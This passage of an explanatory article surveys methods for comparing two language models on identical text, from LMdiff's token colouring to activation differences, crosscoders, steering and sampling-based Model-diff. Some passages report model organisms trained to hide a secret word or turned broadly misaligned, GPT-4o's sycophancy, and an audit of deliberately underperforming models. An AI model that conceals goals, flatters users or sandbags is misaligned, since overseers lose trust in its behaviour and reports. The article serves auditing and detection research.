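# LMdiff and White-Box Methods for Comparing Two Language Models on the Same Inputs

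## What can be compared when two models read the same text

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. When two models receive the same text, a researcher can compare the probabilities they assign at each point in it, or the numbers they compute to produce those probabilities. The pair is most often a *base model* and a *fine-tuned model*, which is the same model after further training. Companies fine-tune models to make them follow instructions or to specialise them for a trade, and the extra training can change more than its designers intended.

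*LMdiff* (Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) is a visual tool that compares the probabilities two models assign to each token. Later researchers looked further inside the network, and much of their work is called *model diffing*, which means finding what differs between two models, usually by comparing their internals before and after fine-tuning. These methods examine the same computation at different points, so it helps to go through that computation first.

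### From text to next-token probabilities

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into *tokens*, such as common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which in current models has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Each model comes with its own tokenizer, and two tokenizers may split the same sentence in different places.

The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer combines information from the current position and the ones before it, and updates the vectors. The vector that the model holds at a given layer and token position is an *activation*, and it typically has hundreds or thousands of entries. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, write it as $h_{\ell,j}$ for layer $\ell$ and position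 $j$. The *activation difference* is then

$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{ft}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}$$

with both models running on the same text. The subtraction makes sense because fine-tuning normally leaves the architecture alone. Both vectors have the same length, and the fine-tuned model began with the base model's way of using them. Two unrelated models offer no such guarantee.

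After the last layer the model converts the final activation into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. This score is the *logit*. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. A token's *rank* is its position when the vocabulary is sorted by probability, with 1 for the most probable.

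Suppose the vocabulary holds only "toast", "eggs" and "cake", and the text so far is "For breakfast she had". A base model gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Fine-tuning on baking documents then raises the logit of "cake" to 3 and leaves the others where they were. The probabilities become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. "Toast" has lost almost two thirds of its probability although its logit never moved, because the three have to share a total of 1. Subtracting logits picks out "cake" alone, while subtracting probabilities shows a change everywhere. (Logits have a quirk of their own: adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities as they were, so a logit difference means something only next to the differences for other tokens.)

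Logits also show changes in very unlikely tokens. If the base model gives a fourth token, "cement", a logit of −8, and that rises to −5, the token's probability grows twentyfold, from about 0.00003 to 0.0006, but the model will still almost never write it. The method in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) is based on such shifts, which can appear in the logits even when they can't be seen in the written output.

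### Why both models get the same fixed text

The more obvious comparison is to send both models the same prompt and read the two answers. *LLMbench* (2026) describes a browser tool for reading them closely, side by side in panels that the reader can annotate. Its examples compare Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o on a prompt about Italo Calvino's *Cybernetics and Ghosts*, and the paper argues for reading the token probabilities as well as the words. This is a good way to learn how two models write, but a poor way to compare their probabilities position by position. Once one model has written "the" where the other wrote "a", all their later predictions follow different text. A gap at the twentieth token may then come from the models or from the nineteen tokens before it. Models also usually pick each token by a random draw, so some differences between the answers may be due to chance.

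The researcher supplies every token of the text in advance, so at position $t$ both models predict the next token from the same $x_{<t}$, even if they would have written something different. No tokens are sampled, so any difference in probability, logit or activation comes from the models, apart from small rounding effects in the hardware. The procedure is also fast, because a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, can process all positions of a given text in one pass, whereas generating text takes a separate step for each token.

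The two models must receive identical tokens. Strobelt and colleagues therefore accept only pairs that share a tokenizer and vocabulary, and Kocher and colleagues also require a shared tokenizer.

The fixed set of texts is the *reference corpus*, and it need not be related to what the fine-tuning taught. Minder and colleagues compared their pairs of models on only the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. Even these tokens revealed signs of fine-tuning on a subject such as cake recipes, but this is an empirical finding that may not hold for every model. Kocher and colleagues found general web text sufficient for most of the models they studied, but a multilingual corpus brought out additional behaviours in models whose behaviour depends on the language of the query. If a behaviour appears only after one particular phrase, a corpus without that phrase may not reveal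 it.

Another limitation of using a fixed text is that it only measures how a model predicts each next token in text that someone else wrote. It doesn't measure how the model would behave when writing a long answer of its own, where small differences in probability can accumulate and lead to a very different answer.

### Putting a number on the gap

At each position the researcher now has two probability distributions over one vocabulary. The usual way to boil them down to a single figure is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

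$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is the average, over tokens drawn from $P$, of how much more log-probability $P$ gives the token than $Q$ does. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change the result. In the breakfast example with three tokens, the divergence is about 1.00 with natural logarithms when $P$ is the fine-tuned model and $Q$ is the base model, and 0.73 when they are swapped. The models disagree most on "cake", which weighs heavily in the average only when $P$ is the distribution that favours it.

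KL divergence measures how much two models' predictions differ, but not what they predict differently. A model that has learned to expect "cake" and one that has learned to expect "cement" can have the same KL divergence from their common base. Strobelt and colleagues left KL divergence out of LMdiff's final interface because they found the numbers too hard to interpret, and kept differences in probability and rank.

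The *negative log-likelihood* of a text, $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, is a coarser measure than KL divergence and needs less information. It uses only the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next, while KL divergence requires the whole distribution at every position. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares two models by the difference between their negative log-likelihoods, which shows which model assigns the text a higher probability.

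### What each level of access shows

Which of these quantities someone can compute depends on their access to the model. Users of a chat service see the written answer. Some programming interfaces also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Anything more generally requires the developer's cooperation or a copy of the weights, the network's learned numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that deployed models often come without access to activations.

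A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites an activation as a sum of a few of them. A *crosscoder* learns such a dictionary from two models at once.

| Access | What it shows | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | What each model writes in reply to a prompt | Collecting many pairs of answers and having another model describe the differences |
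| A few top probabilities | The leading candidates at a position and how close they are | Counting how many leading candidates two models share |
| All logits | Score, probability and rank of every token, including those the model would hardly ever write | LMdiff, KL divergence, Diff Mining |
| Activations | Intermediate results at each layer | Activation differences, sparse autoencoders, crosscoders |
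| Weights | The parameters themselves, and the means to run and alter the model | Steering, moving activations from one model to the other |

The last two rows are nearly the same in practice, since anyone who has the weights can produce everything above them. Comparing the weights directly is less informative than it sounds, because a single weight has no readable meaning, and Minder and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuned models stay very close to their pretrained versions in parameter space. A noticeable change in behaviour can come with a tiny change in the weights.

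LMdiff compares output probabilities and does not use hidden layers, so it is a white-box method only in the broad sense, which covers any comparison that uses more than written answers. Many interpretability researchers would reserve "white-box" for work on activations and weights. "Model diffing" is also used loosely. Barez and colleagues define it as the search for differences in *features or circuits* (internal concepts and the connections between them), which would exclude LMdiff, but Kocher and colleagues use the term for work based on logits alone.

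Comparing two models' outputs does not show where in the network a difference arises, or whether matching outputs were computed in the same way. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input and output behaviour may work in radically different ways, one relying on a robust feature and the other on a shortcut that fails in new conditions. Comparing their probabilities cannot tell them apart on texts where the shortcut still works.

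### Steering and model organisms

Finding a difference in activations does not yet show that the difference affects anything. *Steering* is the common test. The researcher adds a chosen vector $v$ to the model's activations while it writes,

$$\tilde{h}_{\ell} = h_{\ell} + \alpha v$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength, and watches how the output changes. Minder and colleagues took the average activation difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, and added it back to the fine-tuned model at every token position, with $\alpha$ as high as it would go before the text fell apart. One of their models had acquired a fondness for cats from training on nothing but sequences of numbers. Under steering, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist got a reply about cosy cat coffee.

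Such a result is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but it does not explain that behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that an added vector may affect several features at once, and that a direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another.

The cat example is persuasive because the researchers knew beforehand what the model had been trained to do. Researchers train such a model, called a *model organism*, to have a known unusual behaviour so that they can test detection methods on it. Minder and colleagues used a collection of 33, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance about how to bake a cake. Six had trained on bad advice in one field, such as finance, and had become misaligned well beyond it. Six more played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word, and the last was the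 model from the cat example.

The same paper also gives a reason to distrust easy successes on such models. Training on one narrow subject leaves unusually strong traces in the model, which the researchers suspect is a form of overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of these traces. A method that recovers "cake" from a model trained on text about baking cakes may do much worse on a model given ordinary chat training, whose data has no single theme.

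### Where "model diffing" comes from

Programmers have long used a tool called *diff*, which lists the lines that changed between two versions of a file. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah and his colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), which Olah co-wrote, suggests that just as people review software by its incremental changes, they might review a model's safety by how it has changed from a version already in use. The paper traces the problem of comparing models this way to OpenAI's Clarity team, which Olah led, in 2018, and mentions that he presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019.

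The phrase "model diffing" was in public use some years before the crosscoder paper compared the practice to reviewing changes in software. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) summarizes an exchange with Olah, with a warning that it is evhub's interpretation of his opinions. It describes model diffing as systematically comparing models to find what differs at the level of high-level concepts. The post proposes following a model through training this way, so that an overseer can inspect each change, but does not make the comparison to software.

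One reason to compare models is safety. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that people write evaluations for risks they have already thought of, so a fixed set of tests can miss new ones. A test for dangerous chemistry, for example, will not detect a new habit of flattering the user. The post suggests that comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with its previous version might have flagged, before release, the sycophancy that emerged in April 2025, but nobody ran the experiment. Searching without a lead is hard even for people who know that something may be wrong. In an exercise that Kocher and colleagues describe, auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and classified one of the five correctly.

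Comparing a new model with an older version could narrow the search for risks in the new one. Anthropic likens this to a programmer who reviews an update by reading the fifty changed lines and skipping the other million. How much work this saves with a fine-tuned model depends on how much fine-tuning changes. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training, and Lindsey and colleagues cite several results suggesting that fine-tuned models mostly reuse the mechanisms of their base models. But Anthropic warns that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features, of which perhaps only a small fraction correspond to real risks. Comparison also misses any flaw that both versions share, so it works best when people already have good reason to trust the old model.

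## LMdiff: how it compares two models token by token

Strobelt and colleagues built LMdiff to help people choose between language models, a more everyday task than reviewing a model's safety. By 2020 it had become easy to download a general language model or fine-tune one on a set of documents, but hard to choose among the results. When they showed an early version that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, their example was someone who wants to know which parts of a specialised text a fine-tuned model captures better than the general model. A benchmark score doesn't show this, since it reduces thousands of texts to one number. LMdiff displays the text and colours each token by how far the two models differ on it.

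An earlier tool, *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), uses similar colouring to help people judge whether a machine wrote a text. It runs one model over the text and colours each word by its rank among the model's predictions: green for the top ten, yellow for the top hundred, red for the top thousand and purple for the rest. Machine-written text comes out mostly green and yellow because text generators usually pick likely words. LMdiff adds a second model, and its colours show which of the two gave each token the better score.

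### What goes in and what comes out

The user chooses two models and either types a text or picks one from a list of suggestions. LMdiff compiles this list in advance by searching a corpus for passages where the two models differ. LMdiff runs both models on the chosen text and records the probability and rank each model gave to every token, along with each model's ten most probable candidates for that position.

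LMdiff also derives a *clamped rank* from each token's rank by counting everything beyond 50 as 50. Strobelt and colleagues clamp ranks because a gap near the top of the list matters more than one further down. In their example, the difference between rank 1 in one model and rank 5 in the other is more important than the difference between 44 and 60. Clamping only partly fixes this, since it shrinks the second gap from 16 to 6, which is still larger than the first gap of 4. It helps more in the far tail. A token at rank 3,000 in one model and 40,000 in the other has a raw difference of 37,000, which is enough to dominate an average, but a clamped difference of zero.

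Another measure is the number of tokens that appear in one model's top ten candidates but not in the other's. Unlike the other measures, it doesn't depend on which token the text contains. It ignores order, so two models with the same ten candidates in reverse order count as agreeing.

The two models need the same tokenizer and vocabulary but not the same architecture, so LMdiff can compare a model with a larger one from the same family, or with a *distilled* version, a smaller model trained to reproduce its output. The 2021 public version came with nine models in three compatible groups, so only 10 of the 36 possible pairs could be compared. It is easy to pair incompatible models by accident. In the instructions supplied with the code, Strobelt and colleagues list as comparable a DistilBERT model that distinguishes capital letters and a fine-tuned one that doesn't, but the two models have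 different vocabularies.

LMdiff runs each model over a corpus separately and stores each model's results in a file. It can then compare two models by comparing their files, which takes seconds. Comparing all 45 pairs of ten compatible models therefore takes ten runs.

### A worked example with four tokens

Take a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, and one position in a text. Model 1 gives them logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Model 2 gives 2, 3, 1 and 0, so the two models disagree only about which of A and B should come first. For model 1 the probability of A is

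$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^2+e^1+e^0} = \frac{20.09}{31.19} = 0.644$$

and the rest follow in the same way. What LMdiff displays depends on which token the text has at that position.

| Token in the text | Model 1: probability (rank) | Model 2: probability (rank) | Difference in probability | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.644 (1) | 0.237 (2) | 0.407 | Red, for model 1 |
| B | 0.237 (2) | 0.644 (1) | −0.407 | Blue, for model 2 |
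| C | 0.087 (3) | 0.087 (3) | 0 | White |
| D | 0.032 (4) | 0.032 (4) | 0 | White |

If we double all of model 1's logits, to 6, 4, 2 and 0, the probability of A rises from 0.644 to 0.865, and its lead over model 2 grows from 0.407 to 0.628. The order of the candidates doesn't change, so A still has rank 1. This is why LMdiff reports ranks next to probabilities. Strobelt and colleagues write the softmax with a scaling factor, as $p = \text{softmax}(\beta x)$, where $x$ stands for the logits, and point out that $\beta$ easily influences a token's probability. ($1/\beta$ is usually called the temperature.) They add that two models are still comparable if both use the same $\beta$. Even then, one model may have learned to produce larger logits than the other, which has the same effect as a larger $\beta$. Such a model gives the correct token a higher probability where its first choice is right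 and a lower one where it is wrong, even though its ranking of the candidates is the same.

Ranks have the opposite weakness because they discard the size of the probabilities. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, a small change can swap their ranks. Further down the list, where thousands of tokens have probabilities near zero, a token can move hundreds of places while its probability hardly changes.

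The KL divergence between the two original distributions is

$$0.644\,\ln\frac{0.644}{0.237} + 0.237\,\ln\frac{0.237}{0.644} = 0.407 \text{ nats}$$

where a *nat* is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. (It equals the difference in probability here only because the logits of A and B differ by exactly 1.) The example makes it easy to see why Strobelt and colleagues found such numbers too hard to interpret for an interface. KL divergence has no upper limit, so 0.407 on its own is neither large nor small. It has no sign, so it can't be turned into red or blue. Doubling model 1's logits raises it to 0.888, although the two models disagree about the order of A and B exactly as before.

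Leaving it out has a drawback, though, as the last two rows of the table show. If the text continues with C, LMdiff colours it white because both models give C the same probability and rank. The KL divergence is still 0.407, as in the first row, but the models disagree about tokens that the text doesn't contain. White therefore means that the two models predicted this token about equally well, though the probabilities they gave other tokens may differ considerably.

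### Reading the screen

Two *step plots* show the probability and rank of each token in order, with one coloured line per model. Because the plots show absolute values, a reader can see whether a gap occurs at a token that both models predicted well or one that both predicted poorly. The text appears below the plots, coloured by the difference the user selects. Red marks tokens that the first model predicted better, blue marks those that the second predicted better, and a stronger colour means a larger gap. The user can also display a single model's scores in shades of grey.

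Pointing at a token highlights it in both the plots and the text, which helps users find places where the measures disagree. Comparing model 1 from the example with its own doubled version on token A would make the text red or blue when colored by probability, but white when colored by rank. This combination suggests that one model is only more confident than the other. If the ranks also differ, the models order their candidates differently.

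A histogram shows the differences for all tokens in the text. Strobelt and colleagues claim only that if its centre lies clearly to one side, one model is better at reproducing this text. A shift in the probability differences may come from one model's confidence, so it is worth checking the rank differences before drawing a conclusion.

Clicking on a token opens the *token detail view*, which lists every measure for that token and shows the two models' top candidates side by side. In the paper's illustration, the first model ranks "that" first and the second ranks it second. This view can reveal differences that the colours don't show. For a white token like C in the example, the first model's list would start with A, B and the second's with B, A. The user can keep several of these panels open to compare positions in the same text.

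### The case studies of 2021

Strobelt and colleagues tried LMdiff on GPT-2 (published by OpenAI in 2019), its distilled version DistilGPT-2, and models that others had fine-tuned from GPT-2 or patterned after it. These models are now mostly of historical interest, and the findings matter less today than the kind of evidence they provide, which the paper calls anecdotal.

LMdiff compares GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on common knowledge using CommonsenseQA, a set of 12,102 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and four wrong ones. Strobelt and colleagues joined each question to its correct answer and ran the text through both models. GPT-2 usually ranked the correct answer one to five places higher than DistilGPT-2 did. In one case GPT-2 ranked the answer 3rd and DistilGPT-2 ranked it 466th, which led the researchers to ask why distillation had suppressed this piece of knowledge.

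In this example, DistilGPT-2 ranked hundreds of tokens above the right one. It might rank the right token higher if the question were worded differently, so the example doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The ranks also don't measure how much probability was lost. A token at rank 3 can have at most a third of the probability, and a token at rank 466 at most 1/466, or about 0.2%, so the loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to 33 percentage points. The example is also an outlier from a large set in which the typical gap was a few ranks. It is an incomplete test of common sense because it leaves out the four wrong answers. DistilGPT-2 may have ranked those even lower, in which case it would have got the multiple-choice question right.

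GLTR can suggest that a machine wrote a text, but a single model's predictions are a poor guide to which machine. In one of its examples, *GLTR* used the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to analyse a text written by the largest (1.5 billion), and the small model ranked very few of the words outside its top hundred. Strobelt and colleagues reasoned that, of two similar models, the one that wrote a text should give it a higher probability. When they compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2 on a sample of GPT-2's writing, GPT-2 gave an equal or higher probability to almost every token.

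The mathematics supports this reasoning, at least when a model samples its tokens from its full distribution. The model's average lead over the other model in log-probability per token is then the KL divergence, which is never negative. In the four-token example, model 1 writes A about 64% of the time and assigns it a log-probability 1 nat higher than model 2 does. It writes B about 24% of the time and assigns it a log-probability 1 nat lower, and the models assign equal probabilities to the other two tokens. Model 1's average lead is therefore 0.407 nats per token. A single token is weak evidence, but over twenty tokens the lead averages about 8 nats, and a text with that lead is about 3,000 times as probable under model 1 as under model 2.

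The published example is hard to interpret because GPT-2 is larger than DistilGPT-2 and predicts most text better. It also did better on the CommonsenseQA questions, which it had not generated. A text generated by DistilGPT-2 would have been a proper control. If GPT-2 had still predicted that text better, the pattern would show only which model is the better predictor. It is also unclear whether the GPT-2 in the comparison generated the example text, because the paper's corpus of generated text came from a GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and the paper does not give the size of the one it compared.

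That corpus would have allowed a stricter test. The 762-million-parameter model generated it by *top-k sampling* with $k = 40$, which draws each token from the 40 most probable tokens. Every token must therefore rank in the top 40 under the model that generated it, given the same preceding text, so a single token ranked 41 or lower would rule out a candidate model. This test requires knowing how the text was sampled.

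WinoBias contains 3,160 sentences for studying gender bias in how models connect pronouns with occupations. The LMdiff paper adds a phrase to each sentence stating the connection, such as "he refers to doctor", and examines the probabilities of the pronoun and the occupation. In an example about a tailor, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 ranked "him" and "her" in opposite orders. "Tailor" was the most probable completion of the added phrase for GPT-2 but not for DistilGPT-2.

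This shows that distillation can reverse a model's preference between two pronouns, even though the small model is trained to copy the large one. Strobelt and colleagues mention that others had seen a similar effect in image models. The reversal is weak evidence about bias. If the two pronouns were nearly tied in GPT-2, a small error in the copy would be enough to swap them, and the direction of the swap might vary between sentences. Finding a bias would require counting how often the order changes across the whole set, in which direction, and for which occupations.

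LMdiff compares GPT-2 with a version that had been fine-tuned on papers about natural language processing. On the abstract of such a paper, the fine-tuned model gave higher probabilities to technical terms like "BLEU" (a score for machine translation) and "attention", as one would expect. But the original GPT-2 gave higher probabilities to the names of languages and the word "Transformer".

Strobelt and colleagues leave the second result open and ask whether it holds in other contexts. One mundane explanation is that fine-tuning raised the logits of other words that fit the same spot, which made the names of languages less probable, as happened to "toast" in the breakfast example. The token detail view could help check this because it shows which candidates moved up. Some of the gain on technical terms may come from memorizing the abstract if the model had trained on it, but the paper doesn't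 report whether it had.

The fifth comparison used a German GPT-2 and a version of it fine-tuned on both parts of Goethe's *Faust*, from 1808 and 1832. The untuned model consistently did better on snippets from the years 1200 to 1900, for instance on *Simplicius Simplicissimus*, a novel from 1668. The comparison's designers had expected the *Faust* model to do better on other old books.

This case study has the broadest support of them all, because the researchers looked at various books and describe the novel as typical, though they give no counts. It is decent evidence that training on *Faust* didn't produce a general model of old German. It is unclear why. Strobelt and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the style of *Faust*, that the periods may be too far apart, or that the old books may be too close to modern German for the extra training to help. Genre might matter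 too, since *Faust* is a play in verse and *Simplicissimus* is prose. Testing a play by one of Goethe's contemporaries would have helped to separate these explanations.

On text related to the play, the fine-tuned model gave more probability to words like "Hexe" (witch) and "Geister" (ghosts) than the general model did. The word "Faust" is both the hero's name and the German for "fist". It was more probable under the fine-tuned model in a one-sentence summary of the play, but more probable under the general model in a passage about a fight. Lists of the words each model favours would not show this dependence on context, because "Faust" belongs on both.

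An appendix to the LMdiff paper compares DistilBERT with a version fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. DistilBERT is a *masked* language model, trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. On a scientific abstract, the original did far better on almost every token. Strobelt and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, meaning that new training destroys an old skill, and concede that the case is somewhat obvious. Fine-tuning for classification normally adds a new output layer and stops training the model to predict words. The comparison therefore shows that the fine-tuned model can no longer do its old task, but reveals little about what it has learned about reviews. Someone who saw only the colours might mistake the result for a profound change in how the model understands science.

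### What LMdiff can't settle, and whether it still works

LMdiff's main limit, which the paper states several times, is that it only produces hypotheses, and testing them takes statistics on many texts. The tool can't show, for example, which of two models is better at a task. Nearly all the case studies lack a count or a control that the tool doesn't provide. LMdiff is useful for noticing effects that people would be unlikely to plan a study of. For instance, a reader can see within a minute on a coloured abstract that training on research papers seems to make the word "Transformer" less probable.

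The second limit that Strobelt and colleagues name is the shared tokenizer. They planned to add measures that don't depend on it.

The LMdiff project seems dormant. Its code repository dates from May 2021 and, as of September 2025, had six open issues and was last changed on 28 December 2023. The licence still lets anyone run and modify the code, and the instructions explain how to load other models and texts, but getting the data behind the public demonstration requires a private configuration file. People who want to use LMdiff now will probably have to run it themselves and repair it first. According to the paper, users should check that their model loads through `AutoModelWithLMHead`, a component of Hugging Face's software library. A question on the company's forum, *About the origin of the model category names in `AutoModelWithLMHead`*, quotes the library's warning that this component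 is deprecated and will be removed in a future version.

### LLMbench: reading each model's own words

*LLMbench*, by David Berry of the University of Sussex, is a more recent tool that looks similar to LMdiff. It is for humanities scholars who want to read machine-written prose closely. Unlike LMdiff, it can work with commercial models over the internet, and it shows answers the models generated. The project's page describes it as mature, at version 2.8.0 and in use for teaching and research.

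Its probability view colours each answer by how sure the model was of its own words. Tokens with a probability above about 70% stay plain, and the rest go from pale yellow to deep red. Clicking on a token brings up the leading alternatives and the *entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

which is zero when one candidate has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more of them. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit.

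*LLMbench* examines the 26th token of the two answers about Calvino. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "concerning", with a probability of 11.76%, though "the", "through" and "in" were all slightly more probable. GPT-4o wrote "and" at 49.27%, with a full stop close behind at 37.19%. The reported entropies are 2.315 bits for Gemini and 1.567 for GPT-4o. A close reader can see from these figures that Gemini had many plausible continuations, while GPT-4o's probability was mostly split between "and" and ending the sentence.

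Both entropies are approximate. They match, to the third decimal, the values obtained by rescaling the probabilities of the five listed candidates to sum to 1 and ignoring all other tokens. The entropy of five candidates can't exceed 2.32 bits, so Gemini's value is about as high as this method allows. Over a third of Gemini's probability lay outside its list, and its true entropy must have been at least 2.98 bits. GPT-4o's five candidates cover 99.7% of the probability, so ignoring the rest makes little difference. The tool therefore understates the gap between the two models most when one of them is very unsure.

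The two answers had also reached different points by the 26th token. Gemini was describing the essay's themes, while GPT-4o was still explaining where Calvino had given it as a lecture. Berry treats this as a finding in its own right, and warns that the models' tokenizers differ, so even the first 26 tokens are not counted the same way. The tool reports that the models chose different tokens at 281 positions. That is nearly all of the 287 tokens in GPT-4o's answer, as one would expect from any two separately written texts.

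Some of the difference between two answers may be chance, and the tool's other figures help show how much. When *LLMbench* sent the Calvino prompt to Gemini five times, pairs of answers shared 42.4% of their words on average. An answer from Gemini and one from GPT-4o shared 37.1%. Adding a full stop to the prompt produced an answer that shared only 33% with the original answer. On this prompt, switching models changed the wording only slightly more than asking Gemini again, though the samples are tiny and the comparison assumes that the tool computes overlap the same way each time.

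LMdiff avoids this source of noise by giving both models the same text. Comparing the Calvino answers this way would require the probability that GPT-4o gives to "concerning" after Gemini's first 25 tokens, which LLMbench doesn't report. Limited access to probabilities is another obstacle. OpenAI and Google return the probabilities of leading candidates for some models, but Anthropic's public interface returned none for Claude when Berry wrote his paper in 2026.

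## Finding the texts on which two models disagree

Comparing two models on the same text can only reveal differences that the text brings out. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, 2026) studied a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Only 57 of their 1,000 prompts from real chats seemed likely to bring out that assumption, so someone who picked a few dozen texts at random could easily miss it. Several methods therefore search for texts, or places in texts, where two models differ.

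### LMdiff's corpus search

To suggest texts from a corpus, LMdiff reduces the token differences in each text to a single score. Strobelt and colleagues computed this score in several ways, including the mean, the median, the upper quartile (the value that a quarter of the differences exceed) and the top-k, which uses only the k largest differences. LMdiff suggests the 50 highest-scoring texts for each measure.

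The method used to combine token differences into one score can change which text ranks first. Suppose two texts have ten tokens each. In text 1, the first model gives every token 0.2 more probability than the second does. In text 2, the models agree exactly on nine tokens and differ by 0.9 on the tenth.

| Aggregation | Text 1 | Text 2 | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.09 | Text 1 |
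| Median | 0.20 | 0 | Text 1 |
| Upper quartile | 0.20 | 0 | Text 1 |
| Mean of the top 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Text 2 |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.90 | Text 2 |

The mean suits differences that run through a whole text, such as a style that one model predicts better, while the maximum suits isolated ones, such as the CommonsenseQA answer that DistilGPT-2 ranked hundreds of places too low. Adding ten tokens on which the models agree would halve text 2's mean but leave its maximum at 0.9, so a search by maximum tends to return long texts, which have more chances to contain one extreme token. Differences in opposite directions can also cancel in the mean. If half the tokens differ by 0.4 in one direction and half in the other, the mean is zero unless the search takes absolute values first.

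Ranking a corpus by how much two models differ always produces a top 50, even if the models are nearly identical. LMdiff therefore shows a histogram of the measure over the whole corpus, with black stripes where the highest-scoring texts fall. Texts whose stripes are far from the bulk of the histogram are unusual. If the whole histogram lies to one side, the models differ on most of the corpus, and the top 50 may only be stronger examples of the same difference.

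How unusual the top 50 are also depends on the size of the corpus. They make up 1.6% of the sentences in WinoBias. BioLang, a collection of abstracts and figure captions from biomedical papers, has 12 million entries, so the top 50 would be one in 240,000. A search that selective is likely to find the oddest entries in the data.

This happened when Strobelt and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a version fine-tuned on scientific papers. The top-ranked BioLang examples all had severe encoding errors. They contained repetitive, nonsensical strings, which GPT-2 predicted much better than the fine-tuned model did. Strobelt and colleagues concluded that these entries should be removed from the corpus and that the search can also be used to find bad data.

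Repeated gibberish probably scores high because a model that detects the repetition can predict almost every later token, while a model that doesn't will get them all wrong. The two models then differ across most of the text, which rarely happens with ordinary prose. The difference was real, and it may mean that fine-tuning had weakened GPT-2's ability to continue a pattern. But it had nothing to do with biomedical writing, and Strobelt and colleagues did not follow it up.

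### Grouping words from many texts

Given a list of 50 texts, the reader must still work out what they have in common. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) automated this step in *BehaviorBox* by grouping single words in context. For each word in a corpus of about 80 million, they appended the two models' probabilities for the word to a vector describing its meaning and context. A sparse autoencoder trained on these vectors then sorted the words into overlapping groups. They kept a group only if the median difference in probability was above 0.1, or if one model typically gave the words more than $e$ (about 2.7) times the probability the other did. The second condition allows for rare words, whose probabilities may be too small under both models to differ by 0.1. Another language model wrote a label for each group.

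The groups showed differences that an average over the corpus hides. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had a per-word *perplexity* of 9.9, compared with 13.9 for its chat version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. Although the base model predicted better overall, the chat model did better in 17 of the 26 groups, many of which were conversational phrases and common constructions. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size differed in perplexity by less than 0.1, but that comparison produced the most groups, many of which involved tabs, commas and quotation marks.

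These small differences also appeared in text the models wrote. Tjuatja and Neubig chose eight strings from the groups and counted them in 500 texts from each of the two 13-billion-parameter models. Six appeared significantly more often in the texts from the model that had predicted them better. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) looks for groups of prompts instead, and needs only the prompts and the models' outputs.

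### Model-diff: sampling texts from the models

A corpus search finds only texts that somebody collected. Model-diff, the method of Liu and colleagues, considers every possible token sequence of a fixed length whose negative log-likelihood falls in a chosen range. For GPT-2 and sequences of 25 tokens, the range was 2 to 4 per token, so the typical probability of a token lay between about 2% and 14%. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which makes roughly $10^{117}$ sequences of that length. No computer can go through them all, so Model-diff estimates how many fall at each value of

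$$\mathcal{D}(x) = \mathrm{NLL}_A(x) - \mathrm{NLL}_B(x)$$

which is negative when model A gives text $x$ the higher probability. The procedure has four steps.

1. A sampler starts from random tokens and keeps changing them, mostly in ways that make the text more probable under model A. It visits each text in proportion to $e^{-\mathrm{NLL}_A(x)/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature, and combines runs at several temperatures.
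2. Since the sampler visits probable texts too often, Model-diff reweights the counts to estimate how many texts exist at each level of negative log-likelihood. With $T = 1$, a text at level 2 gets about 2.7 times as many visits as a text at level 3. If the sampler made 272 visits to level 2 and 100 to level 3, the two levels hold about the same number of texts.
3. Model-diff draws a level in proportion to its estimated number of texts, picks one of the sampled texts at that level, runs model B on it and records $\mathcal{D}$. Many draws make a histogram.
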